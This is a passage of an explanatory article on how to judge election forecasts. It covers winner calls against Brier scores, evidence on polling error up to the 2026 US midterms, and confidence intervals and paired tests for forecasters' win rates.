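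### The case for counting winners

Most people want to know who will win. On the morning after the 2026 midterms, Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, judged markets and polls by whether they had called the winners of several key races correctly. Candidates, donors and governments also act on who takes office, and for many purposes it doesn't matter whether the margin was 1 point or 6.

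Winner calls can also be used to compare forecasts that contain no vote shares, such as market prices, expert ratings and surveys of whom people expect to win, because these can all indicate a favourite. Rothschild and Wolfers use winner calls to compare two survey questions, and find that asking people who they think will win identifies the winner more often than asking how they would vote. Without a winner-call rate, this comparison would first need a model to turn expectations into vote shares, which Rothschild and Wolfers also provide.

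Another advantage of scoring winner calls is that the result depends less on how the scorer treats undecided voters. Most treatments change the size of a poll's error but leave the same candidate ahead.

### The case against

The main objection is that the rate ignores the size of the miss. Before the 2024 election, the Iowa pollster Ann Selzer published a survey showing Harris ahead in the state, which Trump won by 13 points. Silver Bulletin points out that the poll would still have been bad if it had shown Trump ahead by 1 point. It would have counted as a correct call despite an error of 12 points.

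Gelman and colleagues argue that winner calls are informative in only a few elections. Landslides such as those of 1964, 1972 and 1984 are easy to call, so calling them correctly shows almost nothing. Elections such as 1960, 1968 and 2000 were so close that naming the winner deserves no more credit than guessing a coin flip. A forecast of vote share, by contrast, can be checked against all of these elections.

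In the 2020 election, for example, all five national polls in Hill's selection had Biden ahead, as did four of the five models, so winner calls barely distinguish them. Four of the five polls also overstated his lead, an error that can be seen only in the vote shares.

Researchers who use winner calls often describe the measure as rough. *SocioVerse* (2025), another simulation of voters, calls the share of correctly called states a "coarse-grained" metric. Branstetter and colleagues consider the error in the margin more informative, and Silver Bulletin treats calls as a sanity check. Treating calls as a secondary measure seems about right when both forecasters give vote shares. If one of them gives only a favourite, winner calls may be the only common measure, and the scorer should report the baseline and the closeness of the races alongside the share called correctly.

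### Giving credit for probabilities

If forecasters state probabilities, the Brier score makes better use of them. For n events it is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. When Democrats won the House in 2026, a forecast of 98% scored 0.0004 and one of 84% scored 0.0256, although both had made the same call. The jump at 50% disappears as well: for a candidate who wins, 51% scores 0.240 and 49% scores 0.260. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, the Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe.

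The Brier score still doesn't depend on the margin of victory. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) reports that one model gave Biden a 97% chance of winning Wisconsin on the eve of the 2020 election. He won by 0.6 points, and the forecast scored a nearly perfect 0.0009. If he had lost by the same amount, it would have scored 0.94. The score is also informative only over many events. For the 2024 presidential race, Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, report average daily scores of 0.241 for Silver Bulletin and 0.166 for the best market. Those are roughly the scores from giving Trump a 51% and a 59% chance every day, and the whole difference depends on one event, his victory.

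## How accurate are final polls?

The average of the final week's polls usually comes within about 2 points of a party's share of the vote. This figure comes from Jennings and Wlezien, who collected 30,916 national polls on 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. For the 220 elections that had final-week polls, in 32 countries, they compared the average of those polls with the result for each party or candidate.

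| Type of election | Average error in vote share |
|---|---|
| All | 2.0 points |
| Presidential | 2.7 points |
| Legislative | 1.8 points |
| Legislative, proportional representation | 1.6 points |
| Legislative, single-member districts | 2.3 points |

In a race between two candidates, an error of 2.7 points in each candidate's vote share is an error of 5.4 points in the margin, enough to put the wrong person ahead in a close presidential race. Polls appear more accurate in legislative elections partly because more small parties take part. Polls for legislatures were off by an average of 1.3 points for parties with less than a fifth of the vote and 2.3 points for larger ones. Even after allowing for party size, errors were about 0.8 points lower under proportional representation. Jennings and Wlezien suggest that people vote more out of party loyalty in those systems, and that this loyalty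 changes less than opinions of individual candidates.

Polls become more accurate as the election approaches. The average error is close to 4 points five to seven months before the vote, about 3 points with 50 days to go and just under 2 on the last day. Presidential polls improve the most, starting from an error of 5.9 points 200 days before the vote.

Jennings and Wlezien found no sign that polls had become less accurate over the decades. The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 after 2000, even though the share of people willing to answer a telephone poll had fallen from over a third to under a tenth in twenty years. In 11 countries with regular polling since 1977, errors shrank by about 0.8 points over 40 years. These results are for poll averages, however, and recent elections have more polls to average, so single polls could have become less accurate without changing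 the results much. The data also end in 2017, before some of the largest American polling errors.

Sampling error explains less than half of the total error in final polls. Jennings and Wlezien calculated that chance alone would produce an average error of 0.7 points in the 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes. The actual average was 1.8 points.

### Errors that all the polls share

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues looked for the source of the remaining error in American state polls. They took 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014, and measured each poll's error in the Republican's share of the two-party vote. The RMSE was 3.5 points, about twice what most stated margins of error imply.

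| Office | RMSE from sampling alone | Actual RMSE | 95% intervals that contained the result | Average bias shared by a race's polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 2.0 | 3.7 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 2.1 | 3.9 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President, by state | 2.0 | 2.5 | 88% | 1.2 |

(All errors are in points of two-party share.)

Voters' late changes of mind do not seem to be the main cause of polling error, because polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as those taken a week before. The two remaining possibilities are that individual polls scatter widely around the true result or that all the polls of a race err in the same direction.

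Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls in each race and compared these averages with averages of simulated polls, which drew random samples from an electorate that split exactly as the real one had. The real averages were much further from the results than the simulated ones, even when the simulated polls had twice the normal sampling variance. Extra scatter could not explain the gap, so the polls in a race must have shared an error.

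They then estimated the size of that error with a statistical model. For poll i of a given race, let yᵢ be the Republican's share in the poll, v the Republican's share of the vote, nᵢ the number of respondents and tᵢ the time left until the election:

- yᵢ ~ N(pᵢ, σᵢ²)
- logit(pᵢ) = logit(v) + α + βtᵢ
- σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ + τ²

The first line treats the poll's result as a random draw from a bell curve centred on pᵢ. In a poll without bias, pᵢ would equal the actual result. In the second line, α is the bias on election day, and β lets the bias change as the election approaches. The logit of p is ln[p/(1 − p)], and in a close race 0.2 on this scale is about 5 points. The third line adds τ² to the ordinary sampling variance to account for the effects of weighting and the differences between firms.

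Each race has its own α, β and τ, which all its polls share. Many races have only a few polls, so the model also uses the other races for the same office to estimate what values are plausible. One limitation is that the model has no term for the polling firm, so it counts a firm's habitual lean towards one party as variance.

The last column of the table above gives the estimated size of the bias, regardless of direction. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because different pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and use similar methods to decide who is likely to vote.

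A rough calculation for Senate races shows how much shared bias limits the accuracy of a polling average. If the biases follow a bell curve, an average size of 2.1 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. The error that varies from poll to poll must then also have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points to produce the total RMSE of 3.7. Averaging ten polls reduces the RMSE from 3.7 points to 2.8, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to 2.6. If none of the 3.7-point error were shared, averaging ten polls would reduce it to 1.2.

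Over the whole period, the errors centred on zero, so a forecaster could not have gained by always shifting the polls towards the same party. To do much better than the polling average in a well-polled race, a forecaster has to work out which way the polls are wrong in that race.

The estimates are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between the poll and the election. The treatment of undecided voters also affects the estimates. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) extends the model to the 2016 presidential election and finds much more bias than in earlier presidential elections, a sizeable part of it due to the large number of undecided voters.

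### How often the poll leader wins

*Improving election prediction internationally* (Kennedy, Wojcik and Lazer, 2017) provides the broadest international evidence, with data on more than 500 direct elections of presidents and other executives in 86 countries and polls from 146 election rounds. Its models correctly predicted the winner in 80% to 90% of elections not used to build them. The models relied heavily on late polls, according to Northeastern University's *Despite Trump's win, polling is a strong elections predictor globally*. They also used other information, such as economic conditions, so the 80% to 90% isn't quite the rate at which poll leaders won.

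Silver Bulletin's figure for American polls since 1998 is slightly lower, at 78%. The record of one firm, Gallup, covers a longer period but is much smaller. The American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists Gallup's final figures for the 20 presidential elections from 1936 to 2012. Gallup had a tie in 2004. In the other 19 elections, the candidate leading its final poll won the popular vote 15 times, or 79%.

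| Gallup's final lead | Elections | Leader won the popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or less | 10 | 6 |
| 11 points or more | 9 | 9 |

No final lead fell between 5 and 11 points. The four failures came in 1948, 1976, 2000 and 2012. George W. Bush, Gallup's leader in 2000, lost the popular vote but won the presidency, so scoring by who became president would give 16 successes. Either way, Gallup's leader won every race in which the final lead was large, and did only a little better than a coin flip in close races. There were only ten close races, so one different result would have changed the success rate in them by 10 percentage points.

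Looking at a single year can be even more misleading. *Pollsters Got 'Every Major Election Right' in 2017* (Daily Research News Online, 2017) reports that the market-research group Kantar found the polls had pointed to the right winner in all 15 major national elections it counted that year. The previous three years included well-known polling failures in Britain's 2015 election, the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election.

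### The American record in 2020 and 2024

AAPOR found that national presidential polls missed the margin by an average of 4.1 points in 2020 and 2.6 in 2024. According to 538, the average error of state polls was about 4.7 points in both 2016 and 2020 and fell to 2.9 in 2024, the lowest in at least 25 years.

538 suggested two possible reasons. Fewer firms were dialling random telephone numbers, a method that had begun to produce erratic results. More firms were also weighting their samples by recalled vote, so that the share of respondents who remembered voting for each candidate last time matched the actual result. The types of poll that most often weighted this way had smaller errors in 2024, although 538 called its comparison loose.

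The improvement did not remove the bias. Polls understated Donald Trump in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and many people expected them to understate Republicans again in 2026. Other recent elections gave some reason to doubt this. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* noted before the election that polls were fairly accurate in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, when Trump was not on the ballot, and if anything understated Democrats in 2022. An analysis in The Democratic Strategist (2025) found that the November 2025 polls understated Democrats in all three statewide races in Virginia. In New Jersey, the new Democratic governor, Mikie Sherrill, beat the final polling average by more than 10 points.

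### The midterms of November 2026

In 2026 Democrats won the House and gained nine Senate seats, for a majority of 56 to 44. In *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), Keeter compared early counts in 27 Senate and governor races with polling averages from RealClearPolitics, Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne. Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 races and by about 4 points on average, but in Pennsylvania the polls overstated Governor Josh Shapiro's margin by a little under 3 points. Keeter updated the analysis a week later, when counting was nearly complete in most states, and concluded that the polls had captured the direction of the election but generally understated the size of the Democrats' advantage.

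Morris looked at a wider set of races, leaving out those with less than 95% of the vote counted. Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points overall, with little difference between Senate, House and governor races. In a typical election since 1998, the polls as a group have been off in one party's favor by about 2.8 points. By this measure, 2026 had the fourth-largest miss in Morris's data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

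The error was larger for the national House vote. The Democrats led by about 9 points in the polls, and their final lead is likely to be about 14, an error of about 5 points. On 5 November, with western states still counting, they led by about 12, so the error looked like only 3 points.

Stevenson listed some of the largest errors in RealClearPolling's final averages, using the votes counted by the afternoon of 4 November.

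| Race | Final average | Early count | Error in margin | Leader won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Republican +2.3 | Democrat +7.1 | 9.4 | No |
| South Carolina Senate | Republican +2.6 | Democrat +4.4 | 7.0 | No |
| Iowa Senate | Tie | Democrat +4.1 | 4.1 | No leader |
| Georgia governor | Democrat +0.3 | Democrat +8.6 | 8.3 | Yes |
| Texas Senate | Democrat +2.6 | Democrat +12.1 | 9.5 | Yes |
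| Georgia Senate | Democrat +8.6 | Democrat +18.0 | 9.4 | Yes |
| North Carolina Senate | Democrat +11.0 | Democrat +19.6 | 8.6 | Yes |

The polling averages were as far off in the Georgia Senate race as in the Texas governor's race, but the wrong candidate led only in the Texas governor's race. If the errors had been the same size in the other direction, Republicans would have won the Texas Senate seat and both Georgia races, where the polls had Democrats ahead. How often the polling leader won therefore depended partly on luck.

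This is why commentators could reach opposite verdicts on the same polls. The Kansas Press Association's *I study polling failures* (2026), an opinion article whose writer has published a book on failed presidential polls, called 2026 perhaps "polling's most reassuring performance" since 2008. It judged the polls by whether they had indicated the outcome, and they had pointed to large Democratic gains. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, compared the Democrats' projected national lead of about 13 points with a final polling average of 8.9. The House forecasts can also be read both ways. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, says the polls typically pointed to about 235 Democratic seats, a majority, when the party was heading for around 260.

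Whether the 2026 miss was bigger than the one in 2016 depends on which polls are compared. National polls did well in 2016. The final RealClearPolitics average had Hillary Clinton ahead by 3.2 points, according to the American Presidency Project, and she won the popular vote by about 2. The serious errors that year were in state polls. Kellner considers only the national vote and calls the 2026 miss the largest of any presidential or midterm election this century. Morris combines national polls with those of individual races and ranks both 2016 and 2020 as worse. Both findings can be true, but neither supports the claim that 2026 was the polls' worst general election ever. Morris and Nir (2026) reject that claim in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*.

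Firms also differed a good deal. Five pollsters' final surveys of six close Senate races missed the margin by anything from 2.1 to 7.2 points on average, as Stevenson reported. AtlasIntel's last national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, very close to the likely result. (AtlasIntel also published a ranking of pollsters with itself in first place, using its own projection of the final vote.)

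### Explanations for the 2026 miss

Chance can't explain an error of this size. Kellner notes that sampling error alone could put the lead in a single poll off by 5 points, but not the lead in an average of more than 20 polls.

The best-supported explanation is that pollsters reached a reasonable mix of people but misjudged which of them would vote. Morris's evidence comes from the polls that his site, *Strength In Numbers*, runs with Verasight. These polls weight the whole sample to match the 2024 result, in which Trump beat Kamala Harris by 1.5 points, but respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a survey of actual voters for the major news networks, also found that people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5 points.

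Respondents who were certain to vote also favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the expected result of 14. The final published poll, which used a likely-voter model, gave Democrats a lead of 12. Morris concludes that such models were at fault across the industry, and that those that relied most on past voting seem to have done worst. That is plausible, since Morris and Nir say that new and infrequent voters turned out in large numbers that year.

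This evidence is open to doubt because most of it comes from one series of polls, analysed by someone who helps run it. Morris picked out the "definitely" group after the election, and people's statements about whether they will vote are often unreliable, so the same rule might do badly next time. The Voter Poll is also a survey, so voters who avoid surveys altogether could be missing from both sides of the comparison.

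The main rival explanation is that Democrats were less willing to answer polls (non-response). The evidence for a simple version of this is weak. Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys in 2026, which would inflate the Democrats' raw share and so would not explain the miss. A narrower version is that Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats avoided pollsters. Morris concedes that comparing samples by past vote would not detect this, but he also checked how many had switched. In his final poll, 9% of Trump voters who were certain to vote backed a Democrat for the House, compared with 7% in The Voter Poll. If switchers had been avoiding his poll, its figure should have been lower than The Voter Poll's.

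Weighting by recalled vote is the most disputed explanation. Suppose 50 of every 100 voters in a sample chose Trump in 2024, but 5 of them are now unhappy with him and say they did not. The pollster sees only 45 Trump voters and gives them extra weight to bring their share to 50%. Those 45 are the more loyal Trump voters, so the poll ends up too Republican. Nuttycombe and Foley argued in *Total Recall Bias*, before the election, that this was happening. They estimated that it made a standard national House poll about 2 points too Republican, or 1 point on a more cautious reading of the data. Even the higher figure would explain less than half of the 5-point miss.

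Rothschild cites a Pew analysis that found nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used some kind of political weighting, and asks whether pollsters' corrections for past misses helped cause the new miss. Morris had warned in September that such adjustments might lead polls to underestimate Democrats. After the election, he and Nir defended weighting by past vote and blamed the miss mostly on turnout. Morris's own poll gives that view some support, because it used recalled vote and still got the mix of Trump and Harris voters about right.

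Kellner attributes around half of the error to young voters, who moved further towards the Democrats than any other age group and favoured them by 41 points. This may partly overlap with the turnout explanation, because young people vote less regularly and a model that relies on past voting tends to leave them out. Keeter thinks it is too early to settle on a cause. In the months after an election, states release official records of who voted, which pollsters could use to check their turnout models without another survey.

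## What can a win rate from a few races establish?

A forecaster who gets three out of three races right has a win rate of 100%, but someone tossing a coin for each race would match that record one time in eight. The win rate from a few races is only a rough estimate of how often the forecaster would be right in the long run. A confidence interval shows how rough that estimate is, but calculating one requires a model of how right and wrong calls arise.

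### The binomial model

The usual model treats each call as the toss of a weighted coin. The coin lands on "right" with probability p, the forecaster's true success rate, which nobody can observe directly. The chance of exactly k right calls in n races is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k races out of n. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time has a 51% chance of calling three races out of three, a 38% chance of calling two and a 10% chance of calling one.

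The model assumes that races are independent, so that a right call in one doesn't make a right call in another more likely, and that p is the same in every race. Elections violate both assumptions. For anyone who always picked the Democrat, the model would count Cook's six toss-up Senate races of 2026 as six independent successes. It would also use the same p for close races and safe ones.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) make the same assumptions in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* and call them "maximally generous", because the assumptions let each election provide as much information as possible. Binomial intervals are usually too narrow for races held on the same night.

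### The Clopper–Pearson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for p, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. The best-known method for win rates comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. Suppose a forecaster gets x races right out of n. The two ends of the interval are the values of p that solve these equations:

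- Lower end: P(X ≥ x) = 0.025
- Upper end: P(X ≤ x) = 0.025

The 95% interval runs from the true success rate at which a record this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time, up to the rate at which a record this bad or worse would occur only 2.5% of the time. These two tails make up the 5% that the interval leaves out.

For a perfect record, the lower equation is simple. The chance of getting all n races right is pⁿ, so pⁿ = 0.025 and

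lower end = 0.025^(1/n)

The upper end is 100%, since no success rate is too high to produce a perfect record.

| Races, all called correctly | Chance of doing this with a coin | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 29–100% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 40–100% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 48–100% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 54–100% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 69–100% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 78–100% |
| 20 | 1 in about a million | 83–100% |
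| 36 | 1 in about 69 billion | 90–100% |

A perfect record rules out coin-tossing at the 2.5% level only if it covers at least six races. Five races are not quite enough, because coin tosses would get all five right about 3.1% of the time. One simulation of South Korean voters got three out of three presidential elections right, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

A forecaster needs 36 straight correct calls to push the lower end of the interval past 90%, since 35 gives 89.997%. For long perfect records, the lower end is roughly 1 − 3.7/n, so halving its distance from 100% takes about twice as many races. Even someone who is right 95% of the time has only a 16% chance of calling 36 races in a row correctly.

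By Kantar's count, polls pointed to the right winner in all 15 major national elections in 2017. That record gives an interval of 78% to 100% for the rate of correct calls, so it is compatible with polls that point to the wrong winner one time in five. The interval assumes that the elections were independent, which is more reasonable for elections in different countries than for American states.

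### What the 95% means

The 95% attached to the interval "29% to 100%" describes how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions behind them were correct. It is not the chance that the forecaster's success rate lies in that range, because a particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists treating it as that chance among the common misinterpretations.

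*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what we know before seeing the data with what we know afterwards. Suppose 1,000 people each call six races by tossing a coin, so that everyone's true success rate is 50%. Before the elections, each person has about a 97% chance of getting a confidence interval that contains 50%. Afterwards, about 16 of them will have perfect records and intervals of 54% to 100%, so the chance that their intervals contain 50% is zero.

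The misreading is common even among experts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misunderstandings in every group, including researchers, statisticians and teachers of research methods.

It is safer to read the interval as the range of success rates consistent with the record, though not all of them are equally plausible. A forecaster with a true success rate of 29% would call three out of three races correctly 2.5% of the time, while one with a rate of 90% would do so 73% of the time.

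### Other methods

Most introductory textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed win rate. The same formula gives a poll's margin of error, but it works badly for short records. With three correct calls out of three, p̂ is 1, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That rules out any chance of a wrong call, which three races can't establish.

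The Wilson interval fixes this by using the spread that each possible value of p would produce, instead of the spread implied by the observed rate. It keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a perfect record, the lower end works out at n/(n + 3.84), which is 44% for three out of three.

A Bayesian interval, or credible interval, starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success rate was before the races, and updates it with the record. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the 95% interval for three out of three is about 40% to 99%. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the success rate has a 95% chance of lying inside this interval, an interpretation that people wrongly apply to confidence intervals.

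The same calculation gives the probability of beating a particular rival. After three correct calls out of three, there is a 94% chance that the forecaster's success rate is above 50%, but only a 63% chance that it is above 78%, the share of American polls since 1998 that had the winner ahead. Both figures depend on the uniform prior, which treats a success rate below 10% as just as likely as one above 90%. That seems too pessimistic for a forecaster who can read the polls.

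The Jeffreys interval is another Bayesian method, with a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

| Method | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100–100% | 100–100% | 71–109% |
| Jeffreys | 46–100% | 78–100% | 62–99% |
| Wilson | 44–100% | 72–100% | 60–98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 40–99% | 72–99.8% | 59–98% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 29–100% | 69–100% | 55–99.7% |

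Apart from the Wald interval, every method leaves a coin toss in the running after three correct calls.

### Is the exact method too cautious?

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval "exact" because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Its coverage, the share of the time that it contains the true rate, never falls below 95%. It is often well above 95% because a few races can produce only a few different win rates. With three races and a true rate of 50%, the interval contains 50% however many calls are correct, so its coverage is 100%.

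Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". For 40 or fewer trials they recommend the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, whose coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below that for particular rates. They advise against using the Wald interval at all. When the true rate is 50%, its coverage is 89% with 10 trials, 85% with 12 and still only 92% with 40.

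Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached a similar conclusion about short tests of language models, which pose the same statistical problem. They drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to their nominal coverage at every test size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of them over Clopper–Pearson.

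Several statisticians disagreed with Brown and colleagues in comments published alongside their article. George Casella objected to intervals that cover the truth less often than their stated confidence level: "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that covering the truth too often is a smaller fault than covering it too rarely. They recommended newer exact methods that still guarantee the stated coverage but give shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals, and that the binomial model, unlike most statistical models, is often known to describe the data accurately.

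Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are only approximately true, so "95%" should mean about 95%. They also pointed out that the intervals Corcoran and Mehta preferred could be 8% to 10% longer on average than their own.

Election races are neither independent nor equally hard to call, so the argument that the binomial model is accurate is weak here. A better reason to use the exact interval applies when a forecaster claims to beat a particular rate. After four correct calls out of four, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%. This excludes the 50% expected from a coin toss, even though a coin would call all four races correctly one time in 16. Wilson's coverage may be excellent when averaged over all possible success rates, but a claim to beat a coin depends on its coverage at 50%, which is only 87.5% with four races.

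Brown and colleagues also found that the Jeffreys interval contains the true rate too rarely when that rate is very close to 0 or 100%. For a perfect record, their modified version has the same lower end as the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is therefore safer for testing an advertised record, while the Wilson interval is a reasonable way to describe a forecaster's likely success rate.

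### Records with a miss

Suppose a forecaster gets nine races right out of ten. A record at least this good means either nine or ten right calls, so the lower end solves

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025

which gives 55%. For the upper end, the chance of nine or fewer right calls is 1 − p¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives 99.7%.

One miss in ten races lowers the bottom of the interval from 69% to 55%, so nine correct calls out of ten are about as convincing as six out of six. A forecaster with one miss needs at least nine races to rule out a coin toss, and a forecaster with two needs at least 12.

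The two versions of ElectionSim, the simulation of the 2024 presidential election, called 46 and 47 of the 51 contests correctly. The same method gives intervals of 79% to 97% and 81% to 98%. These overlap almost entirely, and both include 88%, the score from picking the party that won each contest last time. They would be wider if they allowed for errors shared between states.

### One-sided intervals

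Someone who only wants to know whether a forecaster beats a given rate needs just a lower bound. A one-sided 95% interval provides one by putting the whole 5% into the lower tail. For n correct calls out of n, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 37% for three out of three, 55% for five out of five and 74% for ten out of ten. For nine out of ten it is 61%. Five correct calls in a row are enough to put the lower bound above 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses, and 29 are enough to put it above 90%.

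The one-sided interval is legitimate if the analyst chooses it before seeing the results. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, warns that the choice must apply whatever the outcome. Suppose an analyst normally uses two-sided 95% intervals but switches to a one-sided one when a forecaster gets every race right or every race wrong. With five races and a true rate of 50%, this analyst's interval will miss the true rate in two cases out of 32, or 6.25% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a 95% interval allows.

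A two-sided interval is the better default for published comparisons because a forecaster might be worse than the rival, and readers usually can't tell when the analyst chose the method.

### A coin is usually the wrong rival

Ruling out a 50% success rate is a weak test of a forecaster. A more useful test is whether the forecaster's success rate is higher than that of the polls or a simple baseline. Statisticians call the rate to beat the null rate, and the number of races needed for the test depends heavily on it.

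| Rival | Null rate | Straight correct calls needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 6 |
| American polls with a lead under 3 points | 56% | 7 |
| All American polls since 1998 | 78% | 15 |
| Party that won last time, 2024 presidential contests | 88% | 29 |
| Polls in ten close races and 40 safe ones | 93% | 51 |

(The last rate assumes an average error of 4 points on the margin, with leads of 2 points in the close races and 20 in the safe ones. The needed calls are for the two-sided interval.)

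Ten correct calls out of ten would easily rule out coin-tossing. They would not show that a forecaster was better than the average American poll, because the confidence interval for the forecaster's true success rate starts at 69%, which is below the average poll's rate. But the same ten calls would be good evidence of an advantage over the polls if the polls had been within 3 points in every race. The null rate has to come from races as difficult as the ones the forecaster called.

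Grimmer and colleagues found the same effect when they scored forecasters on their probabilities. They simulated a series of presidential elections in which the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each time and an ideal forecaster knows it. That forecaster needs seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who guesses at random. The forecaster needs 2,588 years to have the same chance against a rival whose accuracy is 85%.

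The polls' success rate in past elections also only approximates how they did this time. If a forecaster calls six out of six races correctly and the final polls had the same six candidates ahead, the forecaster has shown no advantage over the polls in calling winners, even if the confidence interval for the forecaster's win rate excludes the polls' past rate.

### Races of unequal difficulty

If some races are harder than others, no single p applies to all of them, and the natural replacement is the forecaster's average chance across the races. Mattner and Tasto (2014) proved in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still contains this average at least 95% of the time if the races are independent.

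For a given average chance of being right, a perfect record is most likely when the chance is the same in every race. A calculation that assumes equal chances is therefore cautious, since it may overstate the probability of a perfect record but won't understate it. For example, a forecaster with a 99% chance of being right in five races and a 51% chance in five others has an average of 75%, and would call all ten correctly 3.3% of the time. A forecaster with a 75% chance in every race would do so 5.6% of the time.

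One-sided intervals are slightly less robust. Mattner and Tasto showed that the coverage of a 95% interval can drop below 95%, though never below about 94.9%, contrary to what several earlier papers had claimed. This affects lower limits only when the forecaster gets exactly one race right, and upper limits only when exactly one is wrong, so the lower limits for good records remain valid. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a compact formula for the corrected limits and prove that no valid rule can give tighter ones, as long as its limit never falls when the number of successes rises. The 74% for ten out of ten is therefore the highest one-sided lower limit such a rule can give.

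So the calculation still works, but the interval now describes an average over one particular mix of races, which may reveal little about the hard ones. Gallup called the popular vote correctly in 15 of 19 presidential elections, which gives an interval of 54% to 94% and excludes the 50% expected from a coin toss. But in the ten elections with final leads of 5 points or less, it got six right, and the interval is 26% to 88%. Gallup's polls may well have been better than a coin toss in close elections, but this record can't establish that.

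An analyst can allow for difficulty by giving the rival a separate chance of being right in each race, based on the size of the lead. If the races are again assumed to be independent, the product of these chances is the probability that the polls alone would produce a perfect record. If the polls miss the margin by 4 points on average, this probability is 8% for six races with 2-point leads, 35% for six with 5-point leads and 89% for six with 10-point leads. A forecaster who calls all six races correctly has beaten a coin in all three cases, but with 10-point leads, copying the polls would very likely have produced the same record.

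## How can one tell whether a forecast beat the polls in the same races?

To tell whether a forecast beat the polls in the same races, an analyst can use a paired comparison, which subtracts one error from the other in each race and tests the differences. Calculating separate intervals for the forecast and the polls and checking whether they overlap is the wrong test, because it ignores that their errors tend to rise and fall together. A turnout surge that throws off the polls in Ohio, for example, will usually also throw off a forecast built on those polls.

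An invented set of six races shows how much this can matter.

| Race | Polls' miss | Forecast's miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 6.2 | 0.9 to 5.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The separate intervals overlap almost entirely, although the forecast was about a point better in every race. They are wide because some races were much harder than others, and that difficulty affected both sides. Subtraction removes it. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of misses and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the differences is

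s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂

With r close to 1, as here, very little variance is left. With r at zero, pairing gains nothing.

### Winner calls: McNemar's test

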